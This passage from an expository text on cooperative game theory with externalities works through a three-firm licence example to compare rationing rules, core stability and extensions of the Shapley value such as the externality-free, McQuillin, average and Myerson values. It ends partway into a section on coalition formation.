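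$$A:\ 180 - 10y, \qquad B:\ 120 - 10y, \qquad C:\ 20y.$$

A and B each buy 10 licences from C, which sells its whole ration and closes. The payoffs to A, B and C are (160, 100, 40) at a price of 2 and (140, 80, 80) at a price of 4. At a price below 2, C would rather produce, and at a price above 4, B would rather sell its licences than use them.

When the supplier divides licences in proportion to demand, a pair also gets 20 licences per member, so the core is the same as in the first section. It contains many payoff divisions in which A and B pay different prices. Under the Shapley value (143.3, 93.3, 63.3), for example, A pays C 36.7 and B pays C 26.7 for 10 licences each.

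More firms would remove this room for bargaining. Suppose there are two firms of each type and 120 licences, 20 for each firm. The two A firms and one C firm hold 60 licences and can earn 360 alone, but they would get only 350 in total under the Shapley figures, so they would leave. The two B firms and the other C firm can earn 240. The two groups' worths add up to the full 600, so each group must get exactly what it could earn alone. The only divisions left are those with a single licence price between 2 and 4.

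Owen proved a general version of this result, in which the core shrinks to the divisions that come from competitive prices as the number of copies of each firm grows. Except in special cases, the core equals those divisions after finitely many copies. *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* gives the exact condition for this finite convergence.

Pricing resources this way can be harsh on a firm that owns more of an input than the best plan uses. *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes* (Perea, Puerto and Fernández, 2012) gives an example with three firms, in which firm 2 is the only owner of two inputs that every product needs. The best plan earns 4 and leaves one unit of each of these inputs unused, so their shadow prices are zero. The other two firms get 3 and 1, and firm 2 gets nothing, though no firm could produce anything without its inputs.

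Firm 2 could fix this by throwing away its spare units. Prices that give it all 4 would then become possible, but the old prices that give it nothing would remain possible too. Perea and colleagues build a new set of divisions by letting firms discard their surplus before pricing the rest. They show that in general no core division can guarantee every necessary firm a positive payment, so their set must sometimes include divisions outside the core. Soyster, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley inspired solutions to linear programming based N-Person cooperative games*, object that Owen's division depends only on the resources each firm owns. They propose another core division that also depends on the firms' technology and prices.

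### Proportional shares, equal awards and equal losses

Gutiérrez and colleagues left the case in which the firms know the rationing rule for later work. Most of the rules in use come from the bankruptcy literature. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, define the main ones for an estate $e$ and claims $c_i$ that add up to more than $e$:

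- The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim, $c_i\, e / \sum_j c_j$.
- Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, but never more than they claim: $\min\{c_i, \lambda\}$, with $\lambda$ set so that the awards add up to $e$.
- Constrained equal losses cuts every claim by the same amount, but never below zero: $\max\{c_i - \mu, 0\}$, with $\mu$ set in the same way.

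With an estate of 100 and claims of 50 and 100, the proportional rule gives 33.3 and 66.7, equal awards gives 50 each, and equal losses gives 25 and 75.

The supplier who divided licences equally among applicants was using constrained equal awards. All three rules give three separate licence firms 20 each. They differ once two firms apply as a pair that asks for 60 and the third asks for 30:

| Rule | Pair's licences | Outsider's licences | A and B together earn | C alone earns | Core |
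|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 30 | 30 | 180 | 60 | Wide or empty, depending on expectations |
| Proportional | 40 | 20 | 220 | 40 | Many divisions |
| Equal losses | 45 | 15 | 240 | 30 | Only (150, 90, 60) |

C earns 40 when all three firms act separately. The merger of A and B therefore helps C under equal awards, leaves it unaffected under the proportional rule and harms it under equal losses. Under equal losses, the three pairs' worths add up to 600, so only one division is stable, and it is stable whatever a departing firm expects the others to do.

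Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, recount O'Neill's result that, under a few mild conditions, only the proportional rule ensures that claimants can never gain or lose by merging or splitting their claims. They add that the equal-awards rule deters merging and the equal-losses rule deters splitting, which matches the table.

Under the proportional rule, the externality returns when a merger lowers demand, as it does in the two-firm example. With a third firm that wants 5 units and a cap of 10, the three firms ask for 19 units if they apply separately, and the third gets about 2.6. If the first two merge, total demand falls to 10 and the third firm gets all 5.

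A supplier can also mix the rules. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose giving each claimant a fixed minimum, or its whole claim if that is smaller, and dividing the rest in proportion to the unmet claims. With a minimum of 15 licences, the pair would get 37.5 and the outsider 22.5, so a merger would still help the outsider, though much less than under equal awards. They note that quota systems in fisheries and dairy farming often work this way, with a survival allocation first and the remainder based on capacity or past production.

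### Do firms ask for what they need?

A supplier usually can't see how much input each firm could use, so the proportional rule gives firms a reason to exaggerate. If C asks for 60 licences instead of 30 while A and B stay honest, the claims add up to 120, and C gets 30 licences and earns 60 instead of 40. A and B are left with 15 licences each. Under equal awards, C would get 20 licences for any request of 20 or more.

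Gutiérrez, Llorca and colleagues (2018), in *Sustainable allocation of greenhouse gas emission permits for firms with Leontief technologies*, study this for firms that use inputs in fixed proportions and face both an emissions cap and a tax on each ton. They use bankruptcy rules to define the games with externalities that the earlier paper left open. They prove that the constrained equal awards rule gives stable allocations of the permits, and that firms can do no better than report their true needs.

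The licence example suggests why the rule is stable. Two firms that apply as a pair lose 10 licences between them, and a single firm gets more than 20 only if the other two accept that loss. The truthfulness follows from the cut-off $\lambda$, because a firm that needs less than $\lambda$ already gets everything it can use, and one that needs more gets $\lambda$ however much it asks for. But the stability concerns permits, while firms care about profit, and A and C still profit from merging under this rule.

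The truthfulness argument assumes, among other things, that firms cannot resell permits. If they can, a firm that needs very little has a reason to ask for more. Suppose there are 100 permits, one firm needs 20 and another needs 100. Equal awards gives them 20 and 80, but if the small firm asks for 50, it gets 50 and can sell 30 of them. The firms need a market in permits to cut costs, but that market weakens the rule's protection against false claims.

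Proving a claim may also cost money. Zumer and colleagues model claimants who pay one rate for each true unit they claim and at least as much for each false unit. A rule makes claimants honest only if the smallest gain from claiming one more unit covers the cost of proving it, and the largest gain does not exceed the cost of a false unit. The equal awards rule fails as soon as honest proof costs anything, because a licence firm that will get 20 anyway has no reason to pay for documents showing that it needs 30. The proportional rule fails too, because an extra unit of claim adds almost nothing when the shortage is severe. The equal losses rule fails with three or more claimants.

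The rule that tolerates the widest range of costs belongs to a family of rules between equal awards and equal losses. With two claimants it is the Contested Garment rule of the Talmud, under which each side concedes the part that only the other claims and they split the rest equally. In the licence example, a pair that asks for all 60 licences and a single firm that asks for 30 would get 45 and 15, so the rule rewards merging as much as equal losses does. A supplier who wants honest claims in these conditions has to accept that firms will combine to claim more.

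Researchers have applied several of these rules to emissions. Moretti and Trabelsi (2021), in *A Double-Weighted Bankruptcy Method to Allocate CO2 Emissions Permits*, start from equal awards. *A novel methodology for public management of annual greenhouse gas emissions* uses the proportional rule and a variant of it to divide EU countries' yearly emissions among economic sectors.

### Orders without a rationing rule

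The supplier could also refuse to ration. In *Equilibria in a competitive model arising from linear production situations* (Gutiérrez, Llorca and colleagues, 2016), the coalitions place their orders at the same time, and if the orders add up to more than $r$, nobody gets anything. The penalty is meant to make the firms limit their orders.

If the demands fit under the cap, the only equilibrium is for every coalition to order what it wants. If they don't, any set of orders that adds up to exactly $r$ is an equilibrium, since ordering less reduces a coalition's profit and ordering more cancels all the orders. If every coalition orders a positive amount, the equilibrium is also stable against groups of coalitions changing their orders together. There are also equilibria in which everyone gets nothing. For example, if the three licence firms each order the 30 licences they want, the supplier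 gives out none, and no firm can gain by changing its order because the other two already ask for all 60.

This leaves the partition function undetermined. If A and B order as a pair and C orders alone, C may get anywhere from 0 to 30 licences, and the pair's worth may be anywhere from 180 to 300. Without a convention about which equilibrium to expect, the coalitions cannot work out what leaving would be worth. Gutiérrez and colleagues consider the fairest equilibria to be those that divide the whole input among all the coalitions, and stress that the coalitions have to coordinate to avoid getting nothing.

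Firms may also be able to choose where they get their resources. In *Competition and cooperation in linear production and sequencing processes* (van Beek, Malmberg and colleagues, 2023), each firm chooses between two locations, then pools what it obtained there with the other firms. Firms anticipate the later division when they choose a location, so the division rule affects how much there will be to divide. The paper proves that the first stage has an equilibrium in which no firm needs to randomise, both under Owen's shadow-price divisions and under any rule that ignores the firms' names.

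### A permit market without a fixed cap

In *The w-value* (Fan and Wang, 2025), no supplier sets the cap. The polluters choose the total themselves and use a market to pay one another. Each of them gains $u_i(s_i)$ from its own emissions $s_i$ and suffers damage $d_i(S)$ from the total stock of pollution $S$. Each starts with as many permits as it would emit without any agreement, $\tilde{s}_i$. The price of a permit, $t$, is the damage that one more unit would do to everyone together, and the emissions $s_i^*$ at that price maximise total welfare. In addition, each polluter pays its own marginal damage $T_i$ for every unit by which total emissions fall. If polluter $i$ cuts its own emissions by $q_i$ and everyone's cuts add up to $Q$, the net payment it receives is

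$$m_i = t\,q_i - T_i\,Q.$$

Since $t$ is the sum of all the $T_i$, the payments cancel out and the scheme needs no outside money.

In a simplified example of the payments, firms A, B and C each gain $12s - s^2/2$ from emitting $s$ units, and each unit that any firm emits costs A 1, B 2 and C 3. The permit price is the sum of these costs, 6.

| Firm | Emissions without agreement | Emissions with agreement | Receives for its own cut | Pays for the total cut | Net payment received | Gain from the agreement |
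|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 12.5 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 18 | 36 | −18 | 4.5 |

Everyone gains, but C, which suffers the most from pollution, pays A, which suffers the least and emits the most. This happens because the starting permits entitle each firm to the amount it would emit without an agreement. Firms that expect such a scheme might also raise their emissions beforehand to get more permits.

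Fan and Wang prove that the result lies in the core under the singleton expectation, which they defend by arguing that countries join and leave environmental agreements freely. In the simplified case, the core condition fails if A and B keep cooperating after C leaves, because C then gains 9 relative to no agreement, twice its gain from taking part.

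## Fair shares: extensions of the Shapley value

The supplier's rationing rule determines what each group of licence firms can earn, but not how the three firms should divide the 300 they earn together. Depending on what the firms expect one another to do, the core allows many divisions, one, or none. The Shapley value always gives exactly one, so it is attractive to an arbitrator who has to set side payments. It pays each firm its marginal contribution, averaged over all the orders in which the firms could join. With externalities, however, a firm can have more than one marginal contribution to the same group.

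In the licence example with equal division among applicants, a partnership of A and C earns 180. If C leaves and applies alone, A earns 120, so C contributed 60. If C leaves and joins B, A still earns 180, so C contributed nothing. Every extension of the Shapley value has to specify how much weight each of these figures gets.

### Where a firm goes when it leaves

De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, split a departure into two steps. Firm $i$ first leaves coalition $S$ and stands alone, which gives the structure $P_0$, and then joins another coalition $T$, which gives the structure $P_T$. The total loss to the members left behind is

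$$\underbrace{V(S,P)-V(S\setminus\{i\},P_0)}_{\text{intrinsic contribution}}\;+\;\underbrace{V(S\setminus\{i\},P_0)-V(S\setminus\{i\},P_T)}_{\text{externality}}.$$

When C leaves A for B, the intrinsic contribution is 60 and the externality is −60.

In an ordinary game, only the Shapley value satisfies Young's conditions. De Clippel and Serrano show that infinitely many values satisfy them in a game with externalities if a firm's "contributions" are the total losses above. Some of these values are not linear in the worths.

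Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, remove the ambiguity by assigning probabilities to the places a departing firm can go. A firm's contribution is the average loss to the group it leaves, taken over those destinations, and a firm whose contributions are all zero must get nothing. They prove that for each set of probabilities, exactly one value meets this condition and Shapley's other three. To compute it, imagine that all the firms start in one room and leave in random order. Each firm that leaves either joins a group outside or starts a new one, according to the probabilities, and its payment is the average fall in the worth of the group inside when it leaves.

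With three firms, the probabilities affect only the worth that we assign to each firm on its own, because a pair always faces a single outsider. Write $a_A$, $a_B$ and $a_C$ for these worths. With the other worths of the licence example filled in, Shapley's formula becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_A &= 120 + \tfrac{1}{3}a_A - \tfrac{1}{6}(a_B+a_C),\\
\phi_B &= 90 + \tfrac{1}{3}a_B - \tfrac{1}{6}(a_A+a_C),\\
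\phi_C &= 90 + \tfrac{1}{3}a_C - \tfrac{1}{6}(a_A+a_B).
\end{aligned}$$

### The externality-free value

Pham Do and Norde proposed in 2007 that a departing firm always stands alone. A coalition then counts for what it earns when all the outsiders are single, and the value is the Shapley value of the ordinary game

$$v(S) = V\bigl(S,\ \{S\}\cup\{\{j\}: j\notin S\}\bigr).$$

This is the singleton expectation again, used to set payments rather than to test an agreement. A, B and C are worth 120, 80 and 40 alone, so A gets $120 + 40 - 20 = 140$, B gets $90 + 26.7 - 26.7 = 90$ and C gets $90 + 13.3 - 33.3 = 70$.

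De Clippel and Serrano derive the same rule by requiring that a firm's payment depend only on its intrinsic contributions, that the payments add up to the total, and that the firms' names not affect the division. In their argument for three firms, what A earns when B and C are partners is not part of any intrinsic contribution of B or C, so B's and C's payments cannot depend on it. The three payments add up to a fixed total, so A's payment cannot depend on those earnings either. The 180 that A earns when B and C merge therefore has no effect on the division.

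A weakness of the externality-free value is that it ignores what a player can gain by free-riding. In one example from the literature, three players together produce a public good worth 24. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 13, and players 2 and 3 earn 14. A player alone earns nothing, except that player 1 gets 9 when the other two cooperate. The externality-free value is (7.5, 8, 8.5), the same as if player 1 could not free-ride.

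De Clippel and Serrano treat the externality-free value as a reference point and calculate how far from it a reasonable payment could lie. They require monotonicity, meaning that if all of a firm's total contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, its payment must be at least as large too. The lower limit on A's payment is then its Shapley value when every coalition with A in it counts at its lowest worth and every coalition without A counts at its highest. The upper limit uses the highest worth for coalitions with A and the lowest for those without. In the licence example, A must get between 130 and 160, B between 76.7 and 103.3, and C between 53.3 and 76.7.

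### McQuillin's value

Ben McQuillin's rule of 2009 is the opposite case. A coalition counts for what it earns when all the outsiders form a single group:

$$v(S) = V(S, \{S,\, N\setminus S\}).$$

Acting alone, A, B and C are now worth 180, 120 and 60, the same as when outsiders are expected to merge. A gets $120 + 60 - 30 = 150$, B gets $90 + 40 - 40 = 90$ and C gets $90 + 20 - 50 = 60$. In the public-good example, player 1's share rises from 7.5 to 10.5.

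McQuillin looked for a general rule rather than starting from a belief about outsiders. The rule had to assign a value to every coalition in every coalition structure, so that its results also form a partition function. His most distinctive axiom, recursion, requires that applying the rule to its own results change nothing, since the rule should leave them unchanged if they are the right payments. Only this value satisfies recursion together with several other axioms. Macho-Stadler and colleagues report that McQuillin also read the theorem as an impossibility result, because no rule that uses all the information in the partition function can satisfy all the axioms.

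Skibski (2011), in *Steady Marginality*, reaches the same value by assuming that a firm leaving one group always joins another existing group. He defends this assumption for settings where new groups are rare, such as political parties or the oil industry. It fits the licence example badly because, when C leaves the full agreement, the rule values C as if A and B would stay together, although they would do better to split up.

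### The average value

An arbitrator who doesn't know what the outsiders would do could average over their possible groupings. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2004), in *Sharing the surplus*, give each coalition an average of its worths and take the Shapley value of the resulting game:

$$v(S)=\sum_{P\ni S}\alpha(S,P)\,V(S,P), \qquad \alpha(S,P)=\frac{\prod_{T\in P\setminus\{S\}}(|T|-1)!}{(n-|S|)!}.$$

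The weights are the probabilities of the Chinese restaurant process. The outsiders enter a restaurant one by one, and each is equally likely to sit next to any outsider already there or to take an empty table. Those at the same table form a coalition. Two outsiders end up together with probability 1/2. With three, all sit apart with probability 1/6, each of the three possible pairs sits together without the third with probability 1/6, and all three sit together with probability 1/3.

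In the licence example, each firm's worth when acting alone is halfway between the two extremes: 150 for A, 100 for B and 50 for C. A gets $120 + 50 - 25 = 145$, B gets $90 + 33.3 - 33.3 = 90$ and C gets $90 + 16.7 - 41.7 = 65$.

The axioms behind these weights include linearity, a zero payment for a firm that never affects any worth, and strong symmetry, which requires equal treatment of firms that play the same part in causing an externality. Suppose A and B earn something only when C is alone and D and E are partners. Ordinary symmetry requires D and E to get the same payment but places no requirement on C's. Strong symmetry requires the same payment for all three, because a move by any of them would destroy the profit. Macho-Stadler and colleagues prove that, given the other two axioms, a value satisfies strong symmetry exactly when some set of weights produces it in this two-step way.

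The requirement about firms without influence restricts the weights. A plain average over all groupings, which Albizuri, Arin and Rubio proposed in 2005, fails it with four firms. The structure in which a pair faces two separate outsiders has weight 1/2. If one partner leaves the pair, it can stand alone or join either outsider, which gives three structures with weight 1/5 each, or 3/5 in total. The two totals have to be equal, since otherwise a firm that changes nothing could still receive or owe money.

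The last axiom, similar influence, is harder to defend. It compares a game in which A earns a profit only if B and C are together with one in which A earns it only if they are apart, and requires that B and C each get the same payment in both. With three firms, this fixes the weights at one half each. B and C have the same power to help or harm A in both games, which is a reason to pay them the same in both. But the axiom does not depend on which grouping B and C would choose. The average value puts the same weight on A and B staying together after C leaves as on B and C staying together after A leaves, although A and B would lose 20 by staying together and B and C would lose nothing.

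Macho-Stadler and colleagues applied the value to climate figures that Johan Eyckmans and Henry Tulkens had estimated for six world regions under all 203 ways of grouping them. Full cooperation raises total welfare from 338.1 to 339.8. Under the value, the rest of the world receives 0.51 of the 1.8 gain, the European Union 0.47, the United States 0.34, and Japan, China and the former Soviet Union about 0.15 each.

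### Myerson's value

Roger Myerson proposed the first extension in 1977. He replaced Shapley's condition on firms that contribute nothing with one about carriers. A group is a carrier if we can work out every worth from its own members alone, treating everybody else as having stayed together wherever the actual structure allows it. The carrier's members must then share the whole proceeds. With additivity and symmetry, this leaves the single value

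$$\phi_i=\sum_{(S,P)}(-1)^{|P|-1}(|P|-1)!\left[\frac1n-\sum_{\substack{T\in P\setminus\{S\}\\ i\notin T}}\frac{1}{(|P|-1)(n-|T|)}\right]V(S,P),$$

where $|P|$ is the number of coalitions in the structure.

The same value is easier to follow through dividends, which Huettner (2026), in *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities*, uses to restate it. Start with all the firms apart and record what each merger adds that smaller mergers do not already explain:

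| Source of the dividend | Amount | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm on its own, all apart | 120, 80, 40 | A, B, C |
| B and C merge, gain to A | 60 | A |
| A and C merge, gain to B | 40 | B |
| A and B merge, gain to C | 20 | C |
| Pair of A and B | −20 | A and B equally |
| Pair of A and C | 20 | A and C equally |
| Pair of B and C | 0 | B and C equally |
| All three | −60 | all equally |

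A gets $120 + 60 - 10 + 10 - 20 = 160$, B gets 90 and C gets 50. The long formula gives the same shares.

A collects the entire 60 that B and C create for it by merging. Macho-Stadler and colleagues object to this. In both of the following games, the grand coalition of three players can earn 1. If player 1 earns 1 on its own only when players 2 and 3 are together, Myerson's value gives everything to player 1 and nothing to the other two, although either of them could destroy the profit by leaving. If player 1 earns 1 on its own only when the others are apart, Myerson's value gives player 1 nothing and the others one half each.

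With three firms, Myerson's value is equivalent to using lone worths of $2V(\text{others merged}) - V(\text{others apart})$, which are 240, 160 and 80 in the licence example. No belief about whether the other firms merge can produce the weight of −1. Because this weight is negative, a firm's share can fall when it becomes more productive. If A earned 130 instead of 120 when all three are apart, and nothing else changed, its share would fall from 160 to 156.7. C's share of 50 is also below the lower limit of 53.3 set by de Clippel and Serrano's monotonicity condition.

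### What the firms pay one another

Since production earns A 180 and B 120 while C is idle, each value implies a set of side payments:

| Value | Weight on outsiders apart | Weight on outsiders together | Shares of A, B, C | A pays | B pays | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 1 | 0 | 140, 90, 70 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 145, 90, 65 | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| McQuillin | 0 | 1 | 150, 90, 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
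| Myerson | −1 | 2 | 160, 90, 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If $p$ is the weight on the outsiders being together, A's share is $140 + 10p$, B's is 90 and C's is $70 - 10p$. A gains 60 when the other two merge and C gains 20, so A's share rises with $p$ and C's falls. B's share stays the same because its gain, 40, is the average of 60 and 20. In the original version of the public-good example, where every player can free-ride and gains 9 from it, all four values give the same shares.

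A and B each take over 10 of C's licences. McQuillin's value corresponds to a uniform price of 3 per licence. Under the externality-free value, the price is 4 for A and 3 for B, and under Myerson's value it is 2 for A and 3 for B.

With three firms, Bolger's 1989 value equals the average value. It assumes that a departing firm is equally likely to join each existing group, regardless of size, or to stand alone. The value has no simple formula. With more firms, adding a firm that has no influence can change the others' shares. A different approach extends the prenucleolus, the division that makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Casajus and colleagues note that Álvarez-Mozos and Ehlers extended it to games with externalities in 2024, using a condition on how the division should behave when some firms take their shares and leave.

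### Taking a firm out of the game

Several arguments for the Shapley value compare a game with a smaller one that lacks one of the players. In an ordinary game, we get the smaller one by deleting every coalition that contains the missing player. This doesn't work with externalities. If we remove firm 4 from a four-firm game, the original game has two figures for what firm 1 earns against a partnership of firms 2 and 3, one with firm 4 alone and another with firm 4 in the partnership.

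Dutta, Ehlers and Kar introduced restriction operators in 2010 to deal with this. These are rules that calculate each worth in the smaller game from the corresponding worths in the larger one. They require these operators to be path independent, which means that the order in which we remove firms makes no difference. Bolger's equal chances for each group violate path independence. For example, when we remove firms 3 and 4 to calculate what firm 1 earns against firm 2, the structure in which 2 and 3 are partners and 4 is alone gets a weight of 1/4 if we remove firm 4 first and 1/6 if we remove firm 3 first.

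For the average value, the right operator lets the removed firm stay alone or join any one of the remaining outsiders with equal probability. In the four-firm cartel example, where a lone firm earns 144, 225 or 400 against three, two or one rival cartels, removing firm 4 gives firm 1 a worth of

$$\tfrac13\cdot 225+\tfrac23\cdot 400 = 341.7$$

against the partnership of 2 and 3. The smaller game is not the same as an industry with only three firms. Casajus and colleagues point out that the three remaining firms together earn 400 in it, since firm 4 is still selling, whereas three firms with the market to themselves would earn 900.

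### The case for the average value

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1989 that the Shapley value follows from a single number for each game, called the potential. A player's payment is the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves, and these amounts must add up to the worth of the grand coalition. Dutta, Ehlers and Kar proved that every path-independent restriction operator gives exactly one potential, and hence one value, for games with externalities. The externality-free value comes from the operator that always treats the removed firm as a coalition of its own.

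To choose among the operators, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, ask for a potential with a direct meaning. In an ordinary game the potential is the expected total profit when the players group themselves at random by the Chinese restaurant process. The same calculation works in the licence example. All three firms are apart with probability 1/6, each pairing has probability 1/6, and the grand coalition has probability 1/3. The totals are 240, 240, 300, 300 and 300, so the potential is

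$$\frac{240+240+300+300}{6}+\frac{300}{3}=280.$$

Without A, firms B and C are apart half the time, with average worths of 100 and 50, and together half the time, with a joint worth of 120. The potential is then 135. The potential with all three firms is 280, so A's payment is $280 - 135 = 145$. The potential is 190 without B and 215 without C, so B receives 90 and C receives 65.

Some other random groupings also reproduce the potential of ordinary games, but only when there are at least four players. Each such grouping that gives every structure a positive probability leads to its own restriction operator and its own value. Casajus and colleagues prove that, of these values, only the average value pays nothing to a firm with no influence on any worth.

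The result has an awkward consequence in an example with four players. Players 2 and 3 are productive, player 4 can reduce what either of them earns alone by siding with the other, and player 1 has no influence. When player 4 leaves the game, player 1 contributes 1/6 to a coalition with player 3, because player 1's position changes the odds that player 4 would have sided with player 2. Player 1's payment remains zero. But Dutta, Ehlers and Kar had concentrated on operators under which an irrelevant player stays irrelevant when others leave, and that requirement excludes the average value.

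Casajus and colleagues added two more arguments in November 2025, both based on the same operator. The first is balanced contributions, Myerson's 1980 condition that A must gain as much from B's presence as B gains from A's. The second is consistency, which requires that buying out one firm leave the other firms' shares unchanged. Suppose the firms buy C out for its share of 65, and C is then equally likely to let A or B use its plant and its place in the queue. A earns $180 - 65 = 115$ with C's help and 150 without it, an average of 132.5. The same calculation gives B 77.5. Together A and B have $300 - 65 = 235$, which is 25 more than the sum of their averages, 210. If they split the 25 equally, they get 145 and 90, the same as before the buyout. Casajus and colleagues prove that only the average value passes this test in every game, given that two players always split their gain equally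 and the firms share out everything.

### The same principle, a different value

Balanced contributions can also lead to the externality-free value. Everything depends on what happens to a firm that leaves. The table shows what the two remaining licence firms would get after one firm's removal, under the operator that belongs to each value:

| Firm removed | May join an outsider (average value) | Always stands alone (externality-free value) |
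|---|---|---|
| A | B 85, C 35 | B 80, C 40 |
| B | A 140, C 40 | A 130, C 50 |
| C | A 115, B 65 | A 110, B 70 |

Under the average value, C's presence raises A's share from 115 to 145, and A's presence raises C's from 35 to 65. Under the externality-free value, A's share rises from 110 to 140 and C's from 40 to 70. Each of these gains is 30. A and B also raise each other's shares equally, by 5 under the average value and by 10 under the externality-free value. So each value satisfies the principle with its own operator, and the principle alone does not favour either of them.

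In 2005, De Clippel and Serrano derived the externality-free value from balanced contributions by assuming that a firm cannot join another coalition after leaving one. In a paper of April 2026, Huettner derives it from a model of networks, in which players cooperate through links and a group's worth may depend on the entire network. He requires balanced contributions only between directly linked players, and a player withdraws by cutting all its links. He proves that exactly one rule meets this condition and divides everything a connected group earns among its members. When all players are linked to each other, this rule gives the externality-free value.

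Huettner stresses that the isolated outsiders follow from the axioms here and are not assumed. That is true of the worths, but the result depends largely on the definition that a player who cuts all its links is isolated. If we instead balance the harm that two players do to each other by cutting only the link between them, the same reasoning leads to Myerson's value on the fully linked network. Barry Feldman found this in 1996, and Noemí Navarro later generalised it.

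The results differ even more on sparser networks. Suppose player 3 earns a dollar whenever players 1 and 2 are linked. If player 3 has no links, it keeps the dollar. If it is linked to player 1, Huettner's rule gives each player a third of the dollar, because player 1 can now threaten to withdraw and so break its link with player 2. Under the rule based on cutting single links, player 3 still keeps the whole dollar.

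The choice of value for the licence firms therefore depends partly on what a firm would do after quitting the agreement. The externality-free value is appropriate if the firm would have to apply by itself, perhaps because the deadline for registering partnerships has passed. If an arbitrator has no idea which partnership, if any, the firm would join, the average value is more suitable.

### Fair shares that firms would refuse

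None of the axioms above requires a firm's share to be at least what it could get by leaving. If each licence firm thinks the other two are equally likely to stay together or split up, the core contains only (150, 100, 50), as the third section showed. The average value uses the same odds and gives (145, 90, 65). A would get 5 less than it expects from leaving and B would get 10 less, while C would get 15 more.

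C's share is so large because of the orders in which it joins last. A and B earn only 180 as a pair, so C adds 120 by joining them. The Shapley value counts that contribution in full for those orders, while in the core it is only an upper limit on what C can demand.

With a common belief $p$ that the other two stay together, B needs $80 + 40p$, and the corresponding value always gives it 90. The shares are therefore stable only for $p$ up to 1/4, though the core is non-empty up to 1/2. Under the singleton expectation, $p = 0$, all four divisions in the payment table are in the core, including the externality-free value. A regulator who could ensure that any departure ended the whole agreement could use any of them. None of the four is in the recursive core, because B must get 120 there and each gives it 90.

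The four-firm cartel has a more extreme form of the same problem. The firms are identical, so all the values give each of them 225, a quarter of 900. A firm that left would earn 144 if the others each acted alone and 400 if they stayed together. Its average earnings under the Chinese restaurant probabilities are 270, so an arbitrator who used the average value would offer each firm less than the arbitrator's own estimate of what it could earn alone.

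### Bargaining procedures that lead to these values

An arbitrator who does not know the firms' margins cannot calculate any of the values. Economists have therefore looked for procedures in which firms that know the game reach the prescribed shares through their own choices. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein designed one in 2001 for games without externalities. The players bid against one another for the right to propose a division, and the winner pays its bids and makes an offer. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves and the rest start again. In equilibrium, each player's payoff is its Shapley value.

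The extension that results depends on what happens to the rejected proposer. De Clippel and Serrano point out that if the proposer goes off alone, as in the original procedure, the outcome in a superadditive game is the externality-free value. This result does not cover the licence game, which is not superadditive. If C were out, A and B would rather not reach an agreement with each other.

Macho-Stadler and colleagues' 2006 procedure adds a stage in which the outside players form coalitions. It produces values of the averaging type, but needs separate versions for positive and negative externalities. McQuillin's value results from a procedure by Faruk Gul in which players meet in pairs and one buys the other out, with small changes to allow for externalities. If externalities are negative, McQuillin's value is also the outcome of a bargaining game with a deadline that he and Robert Sugden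 published in 2016. Huettner explains that the bidding procedures do not carry over to his networks because they rely on balanced contributions between all connected players, which his rule guarantees only for direct neighbours.

Borm, Ju and Wettstein (2015) base a coalition's worth on how the outsiders would respond in their own interest. The coalition first chooses how to group its own members, knowing that the outsiders will then choose the grouping that earns them the most in total (and, if several do, the one that hurts the coalition most). The Shapley value of the resulting worths is the rational belief Shapley value, and they also give a procedure that leads to it. In the licence example, A alone is worth 120, B 120 and C 40. A and B together are worth 200, since they would choose to apply separately, while A and C are worth 180 and B and C 120, as before. The shares are 136.7, 106.7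 and 56.7, so A pays 43.3, B pays 13.3 and C receives 56.7. This is the only value here that rewards B because A and C would stay together without it. B would still earn more by leaving, 120 instead of 106.7.

### The cost of computing them

The externality-free value and McQuillin's value use only one worth per coalition, while the average value uses the whole partition function. Skibski and colleagues estimated that an exact calculation from the whole function would take almost four hours for 15 players on an ordinary computer of the time.

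They propose approximating the value by sampling instead. Each sample draws a random order and a random structure, moves the players into one coalition in that order, and records how much the coalition's worth changes as each player arrives. Each player's average change approaches that player's value as the number of samples grows. For the average value, shuffling the players and reading off the cycles of the shuffle produces a random structure with the Chinese restaurant probabilities. With 15 players, the method took less than seven seconds for a guaranteed error of 0.1. In a test with 12 players, 65,000 samples took 1.5 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for the exact calculation, and the largest error was 0.018.

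The number of samples needed depends on how much a firm's contributions vary and not directly on the number of firms. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true value with a probability of 99 percent, it is enough to take

$$m \ge \frac{(\max-\min)^2}{4\,\epsilon^2}\cdot 2.57^2$$

samples, where max and min are the firm's largest and smallest possible contributions. A's contributions in the licence example range from 60 to 180, so about 24,000 samples would give its share to within 1. Three firms don't need sampling, but 30 firms whose contributions fall in the same range would need no more samples than that. Each sample requires only the worths along one order of joining, which the firms can calculate as they go from the supplier's rule or from the competition between groups.

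## Will all the firms join? Staying out and the stability of groups

An arbitrator who divides 300 fairly among the three licence firms assumes that all of them will cooperate. The core rests on the same assumption, because it tests an agreement that everyone has already joined. But B may never sign, because it earns 120 if it stays out while A and C cooperate, and only 90 under each of the four main values of the previous section.

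### Does free bargaining reach the highest total?

Many economists would answer that B's reluctance can't cost the firms anything in the end, a view that Ray and Vohra (1997) dispute in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*. The argument is that if firms know one another's profits, may sign any contract and can pay one another, they have no reason to settle for a total of 32 when 36 is possible, because somebody can propose the better arrangement and share out the extra 4 so that everyone gains. Ray and Vohra trace this argument to Ronald Coase and describe it as a consensus among economists.

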